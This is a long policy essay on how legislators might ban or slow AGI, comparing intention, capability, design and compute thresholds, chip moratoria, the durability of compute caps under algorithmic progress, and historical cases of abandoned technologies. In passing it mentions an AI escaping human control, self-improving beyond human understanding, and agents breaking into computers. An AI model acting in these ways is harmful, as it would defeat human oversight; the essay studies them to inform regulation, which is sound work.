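Most of Goertzel and Pitt's examples depend on the assumption that a ban must cover the steps towards AGI as well as AGI itself. Legislators who banned only AGI could leave search engines and cleaning robots alone, but they would have very little warning. If a forbidden system is only one small improvement away from a permitted one, even a careful developer might cross the line by accident, and a careless one could cross it before anybody noticed. Drawing the line earlier would add a margin of safety but would also ban some harmless systems.

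Legislators can set a legal limit even when the boundary between safe and dangerous is blurred. Driving does not suddenly become dangerous at any particular speed, but they still set speed limits, knowing that the number will be somewhat wrong for many drivers and roads. Speed limits work because police can measure speed. There is no agreed way to measure general intelligence, so the practical question is which feature of an AI project officials can check, and how closely that feature tracks the danger.

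### Four lines and four cases

Legislators could define forbidden AI by the developer's intention, the system's capability, its design, or the compute used to create it. Four cases show where each of these definitions goes wrong. The first is a Go program such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The second is AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. The third is a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software for hours unaided, and the fourth is an AI that does AI research.

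If the fear is losing control of a machine, the Go program and the protein model are harmless. The automated AI researcher is the clearest danger, because it might design a more capable successor, which might design another, until people could no longer follow what was happening. The coding agent is harder to classify, because most of its work is routine, such as fixing bugs, but a system that writes software well can also break into computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

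| Line | Go program | Protein model | Coding agent | AI that does AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention: no work that aims at AGI | Banned if its makers want AGI (harmless system banned) | Banned if its makers want AGI (harmless system banned) | Allowed if its makers only want to sell a tool (possible danger allowed) | Allowed if the stated aim is cheaper engineering (dangerous system allowed) |
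| Capability: nothing that matches humans across a broad range of tasks | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear until someone tests it | Allowed if it is good only at AI research (dangerous system allowed) |
| Design: nothing highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once | Allowed | Allowed | Borderline | Allowed if specialised or closely supervised (dangerous system allowed) |
| Compute: no training run of 10²⁵ operations or more | Allowed | Allowed | Banned if it uses a very large model, otherwise allowed (possible danger allowed) | Banned if it uses a very large model, otherwise allowed (dangerous system allowed) |

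Developers' intention is the worst criterion for deciding what to ban. DeepMind's founders wanted to build general intelligence from the start, so a strict rule against work towards AGI would have stopped both AlphaGo and AlphaFold. Under the same rule, a firm that only wanted to sell programming tools could legally train a more dangerous agent than either. Developers can also restate their aims to suit the law. And supporters of a ban worry mostly about harm that nobody intends.

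Sanders and Casar define superintelligence by capability, which is much closer to what people fear. A rule based on their definition would not cover AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which outdo people at their own tasks and can do almost nothing else. But because the definition requires breadth, the rule might also exempt a system that was brilliant at designing AI and useless at law or nursing.

A legislator could close that gap by naming AI research as a forbidden skill, but would then have to say how much is too much. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that halving the human share of development work can at most double its speed. By the same arithmetic, cutting the human share to 1 percent could speed the work up a hundredfold. Somewhere between those figures, a useful assistant becomes the kind of system people fear, but there is no clear threshold. An even more serious problem is that examiners can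 test a system only after someone has trained it, when the weights already exist and a thief can copy them.

In his long 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes forbidding AI systems based on their design. He would ban those that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. In the chapter "Engineering the future", he distinguishes these from what he calls Tool AI, which people could go on building. The least worrying tools have only one of the three properties. His examples are an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous, a small language model, which is general, and AlphaGo, which is very capable at one thing. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and he thinks managing them will take major efforts. A general and very capable "oracle" could stay legal as long as it was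 passive.

Aguirre's rule would also allow AlphaGo and the protein model. The coding agent is a borderline case because it is autonomous and usually runs on a general model, and Aguirre would allow general systems at human level but not above it. He also wants any autonomous system to come with a guarantee that limits what it can do, stated as a probability of failure with a reason to believe the number. No developer can yet offer a convincing number for a large language model, so on a strict reading his rule would ban coding agents that companies already sell.

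The design-based rule looks weakest when applied to an AI that does AI research. If its makers train it only for that work, it lacks generality. If a person has to approve every experiment, it lacks full autonomy. Either way, it has at most two of the three properties, so the rule permits it, even though it could help people design a system that has all three. Users can also add a missing property themselves. For example, somebody can turn an oracle into an agent by writing a fairly simple program that lets it act on its own answers. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected many owners to do this, because in fields like trading and warfare a system that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't.

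A compute threshold applies regardless of what a system is for or how it works. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. Even at full speed, those chips would have performed fewer than 10²² operations in that time, under a thousandth of the House bill's threshold of 10²⁵. Keep the Future Human likewise puts game-playing and scientific models well within its own compute limits. A coding agent or an AI researcher that ran on one of the largest models would exceed the threshold, as supporters of a ban would want, but so would a harmless chatbot that ran on the same model.

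The more worrying errors are those that let dangerous systems through. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a general model that is good at writing code. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token (a fragment of text), and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. V3 could not do a researcher's job, but a later model trained with the same compute and better algorithms might. A limit on training also doesn't cover the compute that a system uses afterwards, so a developer could run a permitted model for longer or in thousands of copies.

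### Why compute became the favoured proxy

More compute has generally meant more capable systems, which makes it a usable proxy for danger. Dertouzos would have thought it the wrong thing to count. He wrote that faster machines don't necessarily get smarter, any more than people get brighter by moving their arms faster. He was right that speed alone produces nothing, and V3 shows that the number of operations is a rough guide to ability, but a proxy only has to track the danger roughly.

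The reasons for preferring a compute limit are largely practical. A developer has to plan the compute before training starts, so officials can refuse permission in advance, which a test of the finished system doesn't allow. The count is the same whatever purpose the developer states. A limit also avoids most of Goertzel and Pitt's objection, because officials don't have to decide what general intelligence is, and the call-centre chatbots and cleaning robots of 2012 fall far below any threshold now under discussion. Aguirre combines the two approaches, using the three properties to describe what he wants to prevent and caps on compute to help prevent it.

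Large amounts of compute also take up physical space. Hughes wrote in 2007 that the idea of a "facility" was "completely irrelevant" for AI research, which was reasonable when people could do leading work on a few ordinary computers. But reaching 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days would take about 14,500 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 cards running at full speed. They would draw about 6.5 megawatts and fill a large building, which inspectors could visit.

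## Limits on computing hardware and how long they would hold

The argument for restricting chips predates any compute threshold. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, Berglas (2008, revised until 2012) compared a ban on building intelligent computers with an attempt to stop the spread of knowledge. He thought that once the field came close to machine intelligence, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could complete the work.

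Berglas expected the last step to be small because of the size of the human genome. It would fit on an audio CD, and most of it has nothing to do with intelligence. He multiplied a few percentages and estimated that the genetic difference that makes people cleverer than chimpanzees is perhaps 0.01 megabytes. The percentages are largely guesses, but if he was even roughly right, AI might lack only a few insights, and no government could predict who would have them.

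### Berglas's moratorium

Advanced chips can't be made in a garage because they require ultra-pure silicon, very precise machinery and large teams of specialists. Berglas therefore proposed making it illegal to produce faster chips, which would deprive any AI of computing power. He cited nuclear fuel as a precedent. It is much harder to make than the bomb itself, and he gave this as the reason people are still alive. He also asked whether anyone would welcome a safe, affordable car that ran on plutonium.

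The comparison with plutonium has two weaknesses. Ordinary people use chips every day but have no use for plutonium. And physics fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs within fairly narrow limits, whereas the amount of compute an AI needs falls whenever somebody finds a better algorithm.

Berglas himself also recognized that existing computers might already be powerful enough, especially if someone combined them. So ideally he would also have destroyed existing processors and limited new ones to about 10 megahertz with 1 megabyte of memory. By his account, this was an ordinary desktop computer of 1990 and could run nearly every useful program except games with elaborate graphics. He was thinking of word processors, databases and email, and left out scientific computing, which needs far more than a 1990 desktop. He thought a limit might even improve software by forcing programmers to write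 less bloated code.

He hoped only for a delay of "a few decades or centuries". People could use the time to research AI that would not harm them, although he thought hoping for such an AI was probably wishful thinking. Sotala and Yampolskiy don't explain why he later changed his mind about restricting hardware, but one possible reason lies in his own numbers.

### Ten million small computers

Berglas made what he called a crude estimate of the brain's power from speech recognition. Desktop computers could already understand speech almost as well as people do, and the parts of the brain that do this work take up well over 0.01 percent of its volume. A computer 10,000 times as fast as a desktop would therefore be at least as powerful as a brain. His capped machine was about a thousandth as powerful as a desktop, so it would take 10,000 × 1,000, or 10 million, capped machines to match a brain.

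The world had about a billion personal computers in 2008, so one percent of them would have been enough, even if all of them had been cut down to the size Berglas proposed. A cap on each machine does little to limit total computing power, so its effectiveness depends on how well the machines can work together. Berglas worried about this too, since criminals were already running botnets, networks of other people's hijacked computers.

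Ten million capped machines would be a poor substitute for a brain, though. On Berglas's figures, a brain has 100 billion neurons with about 7,000 connections each. The machines would have 10¹³ bytes of memory between them, or one byte for every 70 connections. They would also have to exchange results over links much slower than the wiring inside a single computer. Cogliati (2025) proposed a similar cap for consumers, 512 kibibytes of memory and 10 million operations per second, but also wanted the machines to have no network connection, or at most a modem running at 1,200 bits per second. Such a modem would take almost an hour to send the contents of its own computer's memory. Berglas did not propose a limit on the link, which would probably do more to stop a botnet than a limit on the processor.

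His cap would stop companies from building AI the way they do now. At one operation per cycle, 10 million capped machines would need about 3,200 years to reach the House superintelligence bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. But a desktop of Berglas's time did several billion operations per second, so his estimate implies that the brain does several times 10¹³. One RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card sold since 2022, does roughly as many. Either his estimate was too low or nobody has yet written the software to match the brain. If the software is what's missing, a cap on new chips would already be too late.

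### Few factories

Gwern Branwen, in *Slowing Moore's Law*, supported the claim about garages with figures. A chip factory, or fab, cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. The Taiwanese company TSMC expects to spend more than $32 billion on one for 2028. These figures imply that the cost doubles about every seven years, rather than every three or four as people in the industry used to say, but that has still been enough to drive most companies out. Branwen compared an earlier TSMC projection, of more than $26 billion for a single fab, with the entire Manhattan Project, which cost $25–30 billion in 2012 dollars.

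Engineers name each generation of chips after a length in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. Branwen cites a 2012 count of 20 manufacturers making 130 nm chips, by then an old generation, and only five making 22 or 20 nm chips. By the mid-2020s, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced chips. All three buy their most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, from one Dutch company, ASML.

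In reply to the objection that regulation would push chip making into many small fabs, Branwen argued that the economies of scale are far too large for that. Manufacturers make a product better and more cheaply the more of it they have made, a pattern that researchers have found in about sixty industries. The engineers who built one of the first computers, in Princeton in the 1940s, found that cheap mass-produced vacuum tubes failed less often than expensive ones made specially for long life. If regulation did scatter the industry, chips would cost more and improve more slowly, which would still serve the regulator's aim.

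Nobody had tried to stop Moore's law, which weakens another objection, that it looks hard to stop after holding for some sixty years. Governments had subsidised chip research throughout, first to stay ahead of the Soviet Union and then to help their economies. They could withdraw the subsidies, fine companies that went beyond a limit, or ban new generations of chips. Branwen expected that if all research ended, manufacturers would find a few more savings and then stop making progress. He argued that such a policy was feasible, but said he could not show that it was wise, because slower growth keeps people in poverty, which kills some of them.

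Branwen was also more interested in which kind of machine intelligence would come first than in stopping AI. One route is brain emulation, scanning a human brain and simulating it in detail. The estimates he quotes for this run from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations per second. The other route is AI that programmers design from scratch, which might need as much computing power, or far less if they found efficient algorithms. Slower hardware would therefore delay emulation more than designed AI and make designed AI more likely to arrive first, which is the opposite of what someone who fears designed AI most, as Berglas did, would want.

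The argument looks better for Berglas's purpose now than it did in 2012, because designed AI turned out to need enormous amounts of compute. Its builders buy very large numbers of the most advanced chips, which only three companies can make. Export controls and draft treaties now rely on this.

A strict cap would weaken the same advantage. In 2012 at least 20 companies could make chips at 130 nm, and Berglas's 10-megahertz processor could be made with much older technology. The less advanced the permitted chip, the more factories can make it, and the regulator then has to monitor how many they produce. In *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, Burns (2024) wanted to limit transistor density, partly in the hope of opening the market to new firms. He was concerned about energy and cost, not superintelligence. He may be a useful ally for people who want slower chips, but Branwen's plan works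 best if no new firms enter the market.

### How long a cap would hold

Suppose that with today's algorithms it takes C operations to train an AI system with some dangerous capability, and that the law limits every training run to C/R. For example, if R is 100, the cap is a hundred times too low for the capability. Suppose also that algorithms improve so that the same capability needs g times less compute each year. After t years it needs C/gᵗ operations. The cap stops working when this has fallen to C/R, which happens when gᵗ = R, or

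t = ln(R) / ln(g).

| Cap too low by a factor R of | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 6 | Years at g = 20 | Years at g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

Because of the logarithm, making a cap much stricter adds surprisingly little time. At g = 3, a cap a hundred times stricter lasts 4.2 years longer, however strict the original was. Legislators also don't know R, because nobody knows how much compute the first dangerous system will need.

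Regulators could keep a cap working by lowering it by a factor of g every year. At g = 3, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁰ after ten years. One RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers, could perform that many operations in 25 days at full speed. If g stayed at 3 for that long, a rule that began with large data centres would end up covering gaming computers.

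### How fast algorithms improve

The rate of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months. The 95 percent interval is 5 to 14 months, which gives a g between 1.8 and 5.3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates close to 3, one of which is Dario Amodei's guess of about 4.

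Estimates that include more recent models are higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay in the research organisation Epoch AI's newsletter that gives only its writer's own views, collects several of them. One, from 2025, has a central value of 6 and intervals that run from 2 to 50 across different families of models. The essay's writer, who had worked on some of these estimates, guessed 10, with an 80 percent chance that the truth lay between 2 and 50. He said he had little trust in the numbers. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and one of his own papers had assumed that every laboratory has equally good software at any moment. A critic calculated that this assumption could have made progress look as much as nine times too fast.

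The highest rate in the table is from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Sotala worked. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the smallest training run that reached a given test score had shrunk. One way of averaging the results gave about 60× per year, and the median was 16×. He expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

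The individual results range from about 2 at one test score to about 30,000 at another. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic said this spread suggested that the method was unreliable, and blamed two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute. Scher left them out and still got 44 and 16. The critic withdrew the complaint about those models but not the general objection to the method, then forecast that matching the score of a September 2025 DeepSeek model would take about 13 times less compute a year later. Scher and the critic therefore disagreed about the method but expected fairly similar progress, and both thought that 3 was too low.

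Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly others can match an existing result. Catch-up is easier than being first, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT for 3 percent of the training compute. If a worldwide cap stops anyone from training the larger model, there is nothing to distil, and the catch-up rate overstates how fast the cap will fail. But if a government sets the cap below the level of existing models, developers can still use those models' weights for distillation. A cap will therefore hold better if lawmakers set it before anyone reaches the capabilities it is meant to prevent.

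The rate also depends on what researchers measure. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a 2020 study of image recognition found a 44-fold saving in compute since the 2012 program AlexNet. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, which is a g of only about 1.7. A harder target would have made algorithms look more important, because early programs might need almost unlimited compute to reach it. Superintelligence, which lawmakers would be trying to prevent, is a very hard target.

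These rates put Berglas's hope in perspective. One of his capped machines is 10 million times weaker than his brain. At g = 3 it would catch up in about 15 years, and at the image-recognition rate in about 31. For the cap to last a century, algorithms would have to improve by less than 18 percent a year. (This is a rough comparison, since he estimated the power needed to run a mind and the rates are mostly about training one.)

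g does not have to stay constant either. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) traces the history of ordinary computer algorithms, such as those for sorting a list. In the 1970s researchers found 23 new families of algorithm and improved 34 percent of the older ones, and both rates fell in later decades. Some of the algorithms may already have been as good as mathematics allows. AI algorithms must have a limit of this kind too, but nobody knows where it is.

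### Better algorithms need chips too

The formula assumes that algorithmic progress would continue at the same speed under a cap. There is good reason to doubt this, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that if computing had never become cheaper, most of the clever ideas of recent decades would not have happened, however clever the researchers were, because they could not have afforded the trial and error. The Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas work only at large scale. For example, training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with the small models of 2019.

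In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and his co-authors trained small models with old and new methods and compared the compute that each needed. The biggest change was from the LSTM, an older design of neural network, to the transformer, which nearly all large language models now use. According to the Epoch AI essay, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend is extended to 10²³ operations, the transformer is more than 20,000 times as efficient. Much of the seemingly steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from a couple of inventions whose benefits grow as companies spend more on compute.

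If that's right, a low cap slows g itself. The 20,000-fold gain equals about 2.2-fold a year, which implies roughly twelve years. Gundlach and his co-authors think the total gain at 10¹⁶ operations could be only 20-fold, or less than 1.3-fold a year over the same twelve years. At that rate, a cap a hundred times too low would last about 18 years instead of the 4.2 in the table.

This is encouraging for supporters of hardware restriction, but it rests on one paper and a very long extrapolation. None of the experiments went above 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure for 10²³ comes from extending a line by five orders of magnitude. The figure for small training runs is better supported, but an RTX 4090 can do 10¹⁶ operations in about two minutes (Berglas's machine would need nearly 32 years), and no one has proposed a bill or treaty with a limit anywhere near that low. The experiments also left out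 improvements made after the main training, and the paper relied on other people's estimates for the effect of better data. A cap on chips wouldn't stop people from writing better training examples, and these may matter a good deal. According to the Epoch AI essay, AI became more capable over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

AI systems that do research could instead raise g, perhaps by finding in months what would have taken people decades. The Epoch AI author leaned towards thinking that a shortage of compute would hold this back, but he gave about a 15 percent chance to something like a 100,000-fold gain in one year. At that speed, a cap set at a hundredth of the compute needed for superintelligence would last about five months. The cap would therefore have to be in place while people are still doing most of the research.

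### Chips that already exist

A ban on making faster chips doesn't affect the chips people already own, and waiting for those to wear out wouldn't help much. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, half would still be working after six and a half years. By then, if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year (g = 3), it would have fallen more than a thousandfold.

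Berglas proposed destroying computers, but he didn't explain who would collect them or what their owners would get in return. A government could start with large data centres, where the most powerful chips are concentrated in a few buildings. Collecting every gaming card would be much harder, and at first it would be unnecessary, because cards scattered among millions of homes are a poor substitute for a data centre. They become a better substitute as the compute needed for AI falls.

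Freezing chip production would still slow AI progress even if nobody gave up the chips they already had. Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute improved language models more than better algorithms did from 2012 to 2023. If the world's stock of chips stopped growing, developers would lose the larger of these two sources of progress. They could make up for some of the loss by buying chips from one another or training for longer. A limit on chip speed, like Berglas's, can't prevent a developer from running chips for years, but a limit on the total compute of a training run can.

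### The hardware-overhang objection

The longer a ban on AI lasts while chips keep improving, the larger the hardware overhang it leaves. Suppose a law forbids large training runs for ten years while the world's computing power keeps doubling every year. Whoever then broke the law, or was first to start after it ended, could use about a thousand times as much compute as anyone had when the ban began. AI that might have improved a little every year, giving people time to notice problems, would improve all at once. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a related argument from Goertzel and Pitt for building AGI early, while hardware is "still primitive enough that progress will be slow and gradual".

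This is a serious objection to banning research alone, and to capping training runs while chip makers carry on as before. It is a much weaker objection to limiting chip production, because that would keep hardware primitive. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to build AGI and Berglas wanted to prevent it, but anyone who accepts Goertzel and Pitt's reasoning about hardware has some reason to support his moratorium.

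The overhang might also be smaller than the objection assumes. Fabs recover their costs only by selling chips in huge volumes, and AI companies are now among the biggest buyers of advanced chips. If the law stopped these companies from training large models, they would presumably buy fewer chips, and the next generation of fabs might not be worth building. The stock of chips would then grow more slowly than before the ban. The size of the slowdown would depend on demand for other uses, including running the AI systems that the law still permits.

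A limit on chips can create an overhang of algorithms rather than hardware. Researchers would keep publishing algorithms that nobody was allowed to try at full scale. If the limit suddenly ended after ten years, developers could try all of them at once. The need for large experiments would soften the resulting jump in AI capabilities, because researchers wouldn't yet know which algorithms worked.

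They would also have to wait for the chips. Branwen's best evidence for this is about hard drives. Their price per unit of storage had been halving roughly every year until October 2011, when floods in Thailand hit factories with about a quarter of the world's capacity. Prices did not drop quickly to the old trend once the factories reopened, even though engineers elsewhere had kept working. Branwen predicted, without assuming any such catch-up, that a dollar would buy 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought only 33. The storage company Backblaze found that prices took two years just to return to their pre-flood level.

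Hard drives are an imperfect comparison for processors, and their makers were merging into three companies at the time, which probably kept prices up. But fabs are more expensive than hard-drive factories and take years to build. If governments had held chip production down for a decade, the supply of hardware would probably recover slowly, delaying a developer who wanted to exploit the better algorithms. That wouldn't be true if governments had let chips pile up in warehouses or let their owners keep them for other work.

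## Whether any technology has been given up before

Sotala and Yampolskiy dismissed relinquishment partly because they knew of no precedent for it. Supporters reply by listing technologies that people have given up. Those lists contain some historical errors, and the well-documented cases vary a good deal in how closely they resemble AGI.

### The biological weapons ban

Joy called the American decision to abandon biological weapons a "shining example of relinquishment". On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would stop developing and making biological weapons and would destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, and by early 1973 the United States had destroyed its stocks.

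As Joy explains it, biological weapons took enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States was paying to create threats to itself. This reasoning fits AI better than he could have known in 2000, because a large model costs a great deal to train and almost nothing to copy. But Nixon also gave up biological weapons because he had nuclear weapons, which deterred enemies far more reliably than germs that drift with the wind and take days to work. A country that gave up AGI would have no comparable alternative.

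The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, make or stockpile biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty does not provide for inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

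The Soviet government joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the mid-1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine organisation while working on plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and outside scientists could not determine the cause until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

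Alibek also said that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon. They assumed the Americans were hiding a programme, and he changed his mind only after touring the old American sites in 1991. The American renunciation lasted, but it did not convince the country's main rival. Members of the convention spent years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect its companies' trade secrets.

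The treaty may still have done some good. In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter surveying earlier attempts to control technology, Sandberg thinks that the strong taboo on biological weapons has slowed their spread, but that the risk may now be growing.

Hughes correctly objects that no country ever gave up vaccines or other peaceful biology, and the convention never required it. Kurzweil would call this fine-grained relinquishment. Exempting peaceful work also made cheating easier. A plant that grows microbes for vaccines can grow them for weapons, so Biopreparat could use its civilian work to hide its weapons work. A law that banned AGI and left the rest of the AI industry alone would create the same kind of cover for building AGI.

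### McKibben's examples

McKibben's examples of abandoned technologies are China's ocean voyages in the 1400s, Japan's firearms in the 1600s, and more recently DDT, CFCs and genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer the two oldest by pointing out that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. This is a weak reply to anyone who wants time to make AI safe, since two centuries would be more than enough. A more serious problem with these two examples is that neither country gave up the technology in a way that supports McKibben's argument.

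The Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven voyages between 1405 and 1433, and then the court stopped paying for them. China's bans on overseas trade, which Sandberg dates from 1371 to 1727, began 34 years before he set out and coexisted with the voyages for decades, though writers on technology often connect the bans with the end of the voyages. Sandberg calls the bans' content, length and effect "highly debatable". Officials meant them to stop pirates and rebels, and changed their purpose and strictness from one dynasty to the next. There is little sign that anyone thought ships were too dangerous to have.

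The claim that Japan gave up guns comes mostly from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free. Enomoto, a scholar at Meiji University in Tokyo, writes that most English-language accounts draw heavily on this book, and that Japanese historians have severely criticised it and dismissed its argument. The historian David Howell has described how peasants of the period kept guns to drive wild boar and other animals from their fields. Samurai had little reason to shoot at each other, because the Tokugawa shoguns had won the civil wars and ruled a country at peace. This looks much more like gun control than relinquishment, and it happened under a single government with no serious foreign rival for two centuries. *Paths Untaken* (2022),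 an essay on technological restraint by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, published by Verfassungsblog, still lists a 250-year firearms ban.

McKibben's modern examples are stronger. The United States banned nearly all uses of DDT in 1972, but some countries still spray it indoors against malaria, as the treaty restricting it allows. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that DDT and CFCs had reasonable alternatives, while AGI probably has none. DDT was also becoming less useful because, as Joy mentions, malarial mosquitoes had become resistant to it.

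CFCs are the best case on the list. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every member of the United Nations has joined, production has almost ended. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, so they had less reason to resist. Scientists can also detect cheating by sampling the air, a method that would not reveal an AI training run. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although no country admitted making it. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell.

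Some regions have restricted genetically modified crops while others have adopted them. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that the crops are widely used in the United States, where they now account for more than 90 percent of the maize, soybeans and cotton. Farmers in the European Union grow very few, and Sandberg counts this as a success for the restrictions there. Europeans could keep the crops out of their fields without American agreement, but a regional ban on AGI would not protect the region if a system built elsewhere escaped human control.

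### Scientists who held back

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a way of splicing genes from one organism into another. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and kept a few off limits. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American research, issued guidelines based on these rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not occur.

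According to Berg, researchers everywhere observed the pause. It was easy to keep because the technique was about a year old, few laboratories could use it, most of them depended on public grants, and nobody was selling a product yet. Biologists lost little by waiting seven months. AI companies would lose much more from even a short halt, because they already have products, investors and large staffs.

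The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda at the Asilomar conference. In the same years the Soviet biological weapons programme was adopting the new genetic methods to make more dangerous pathogens, so the people most likely to misuse recombinant DNA were outside the agreement.

Human reproductive cloning is a longer-lasting case. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many governments banned the cloning of people. No binding worldwide treaty prohibits it, and the United States has no federal ban. Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has shown that they have cloned a human. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counts cloning and the genetic modification of humans among the valuable technologies that countries barely pursue, without any explicit agreement, even though these technologies could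 make them more competitive.

Sandberg's simpler explanation is that very few people want human cloning. He is probably right about cloning, because a clone takes two decades to grow up and is of little use to a government that wants quick results. More people would want genetic modification, and the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the norm against it. In 2018 he announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court later sent him to prison. The norm survived because his experiments produced only three children and threatened nobody else, whereas a norm against AGI might not survive a single violation.

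The most recent case is mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that people's immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless compelling evidence emerged that it was safe. Kate Adamala, one of the lead authors, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

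The proposal gained support the following year but did not become a binding ban. Nearly a hundred people at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary agreed that nobody should create mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Scientists met again in Paris and Manchester and argued over which steps towards mirror life to forbid. The hardest example was a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery that assembles proteins. It could help chemists make drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but it would remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Goertzel and Pitt had the same difficulty with the steps towards AGI.

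The argument against mirror life is closer to the argument against AGI than any of the others. One escape could be irreversible, and the warning came before anyone could build a mirror bacterium, partly from people who had wanted to build one. Those who gave the warning thought that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need a large investment. But hardly anyone wants one for its own sake, and chemists can already make small mirror molecules without it. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can stop it from spreading once the designs and skills exist. AGI was still at the easier stage when Joy wrote. Now many of the skills it would probably need are widespread, even if the last steps are missing.

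### Valuable technologies that people held back

Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, disputes the idea that people give up only what they can easily do without, which the cases so far could suggest. She says that American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although these bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also argues that much weaker obstacles than a ban can hold up a valuable technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, yet nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

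Her colleagues looked for cases in which someone had a large incentive to pursue a technology and did not. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from three of them:

- Geoengineering, here mainly spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion. Scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments.
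- Nuclear power faces bans in some countries and expensive rules in others. Korzekwa estimates that restricting it sometimes costs a country tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
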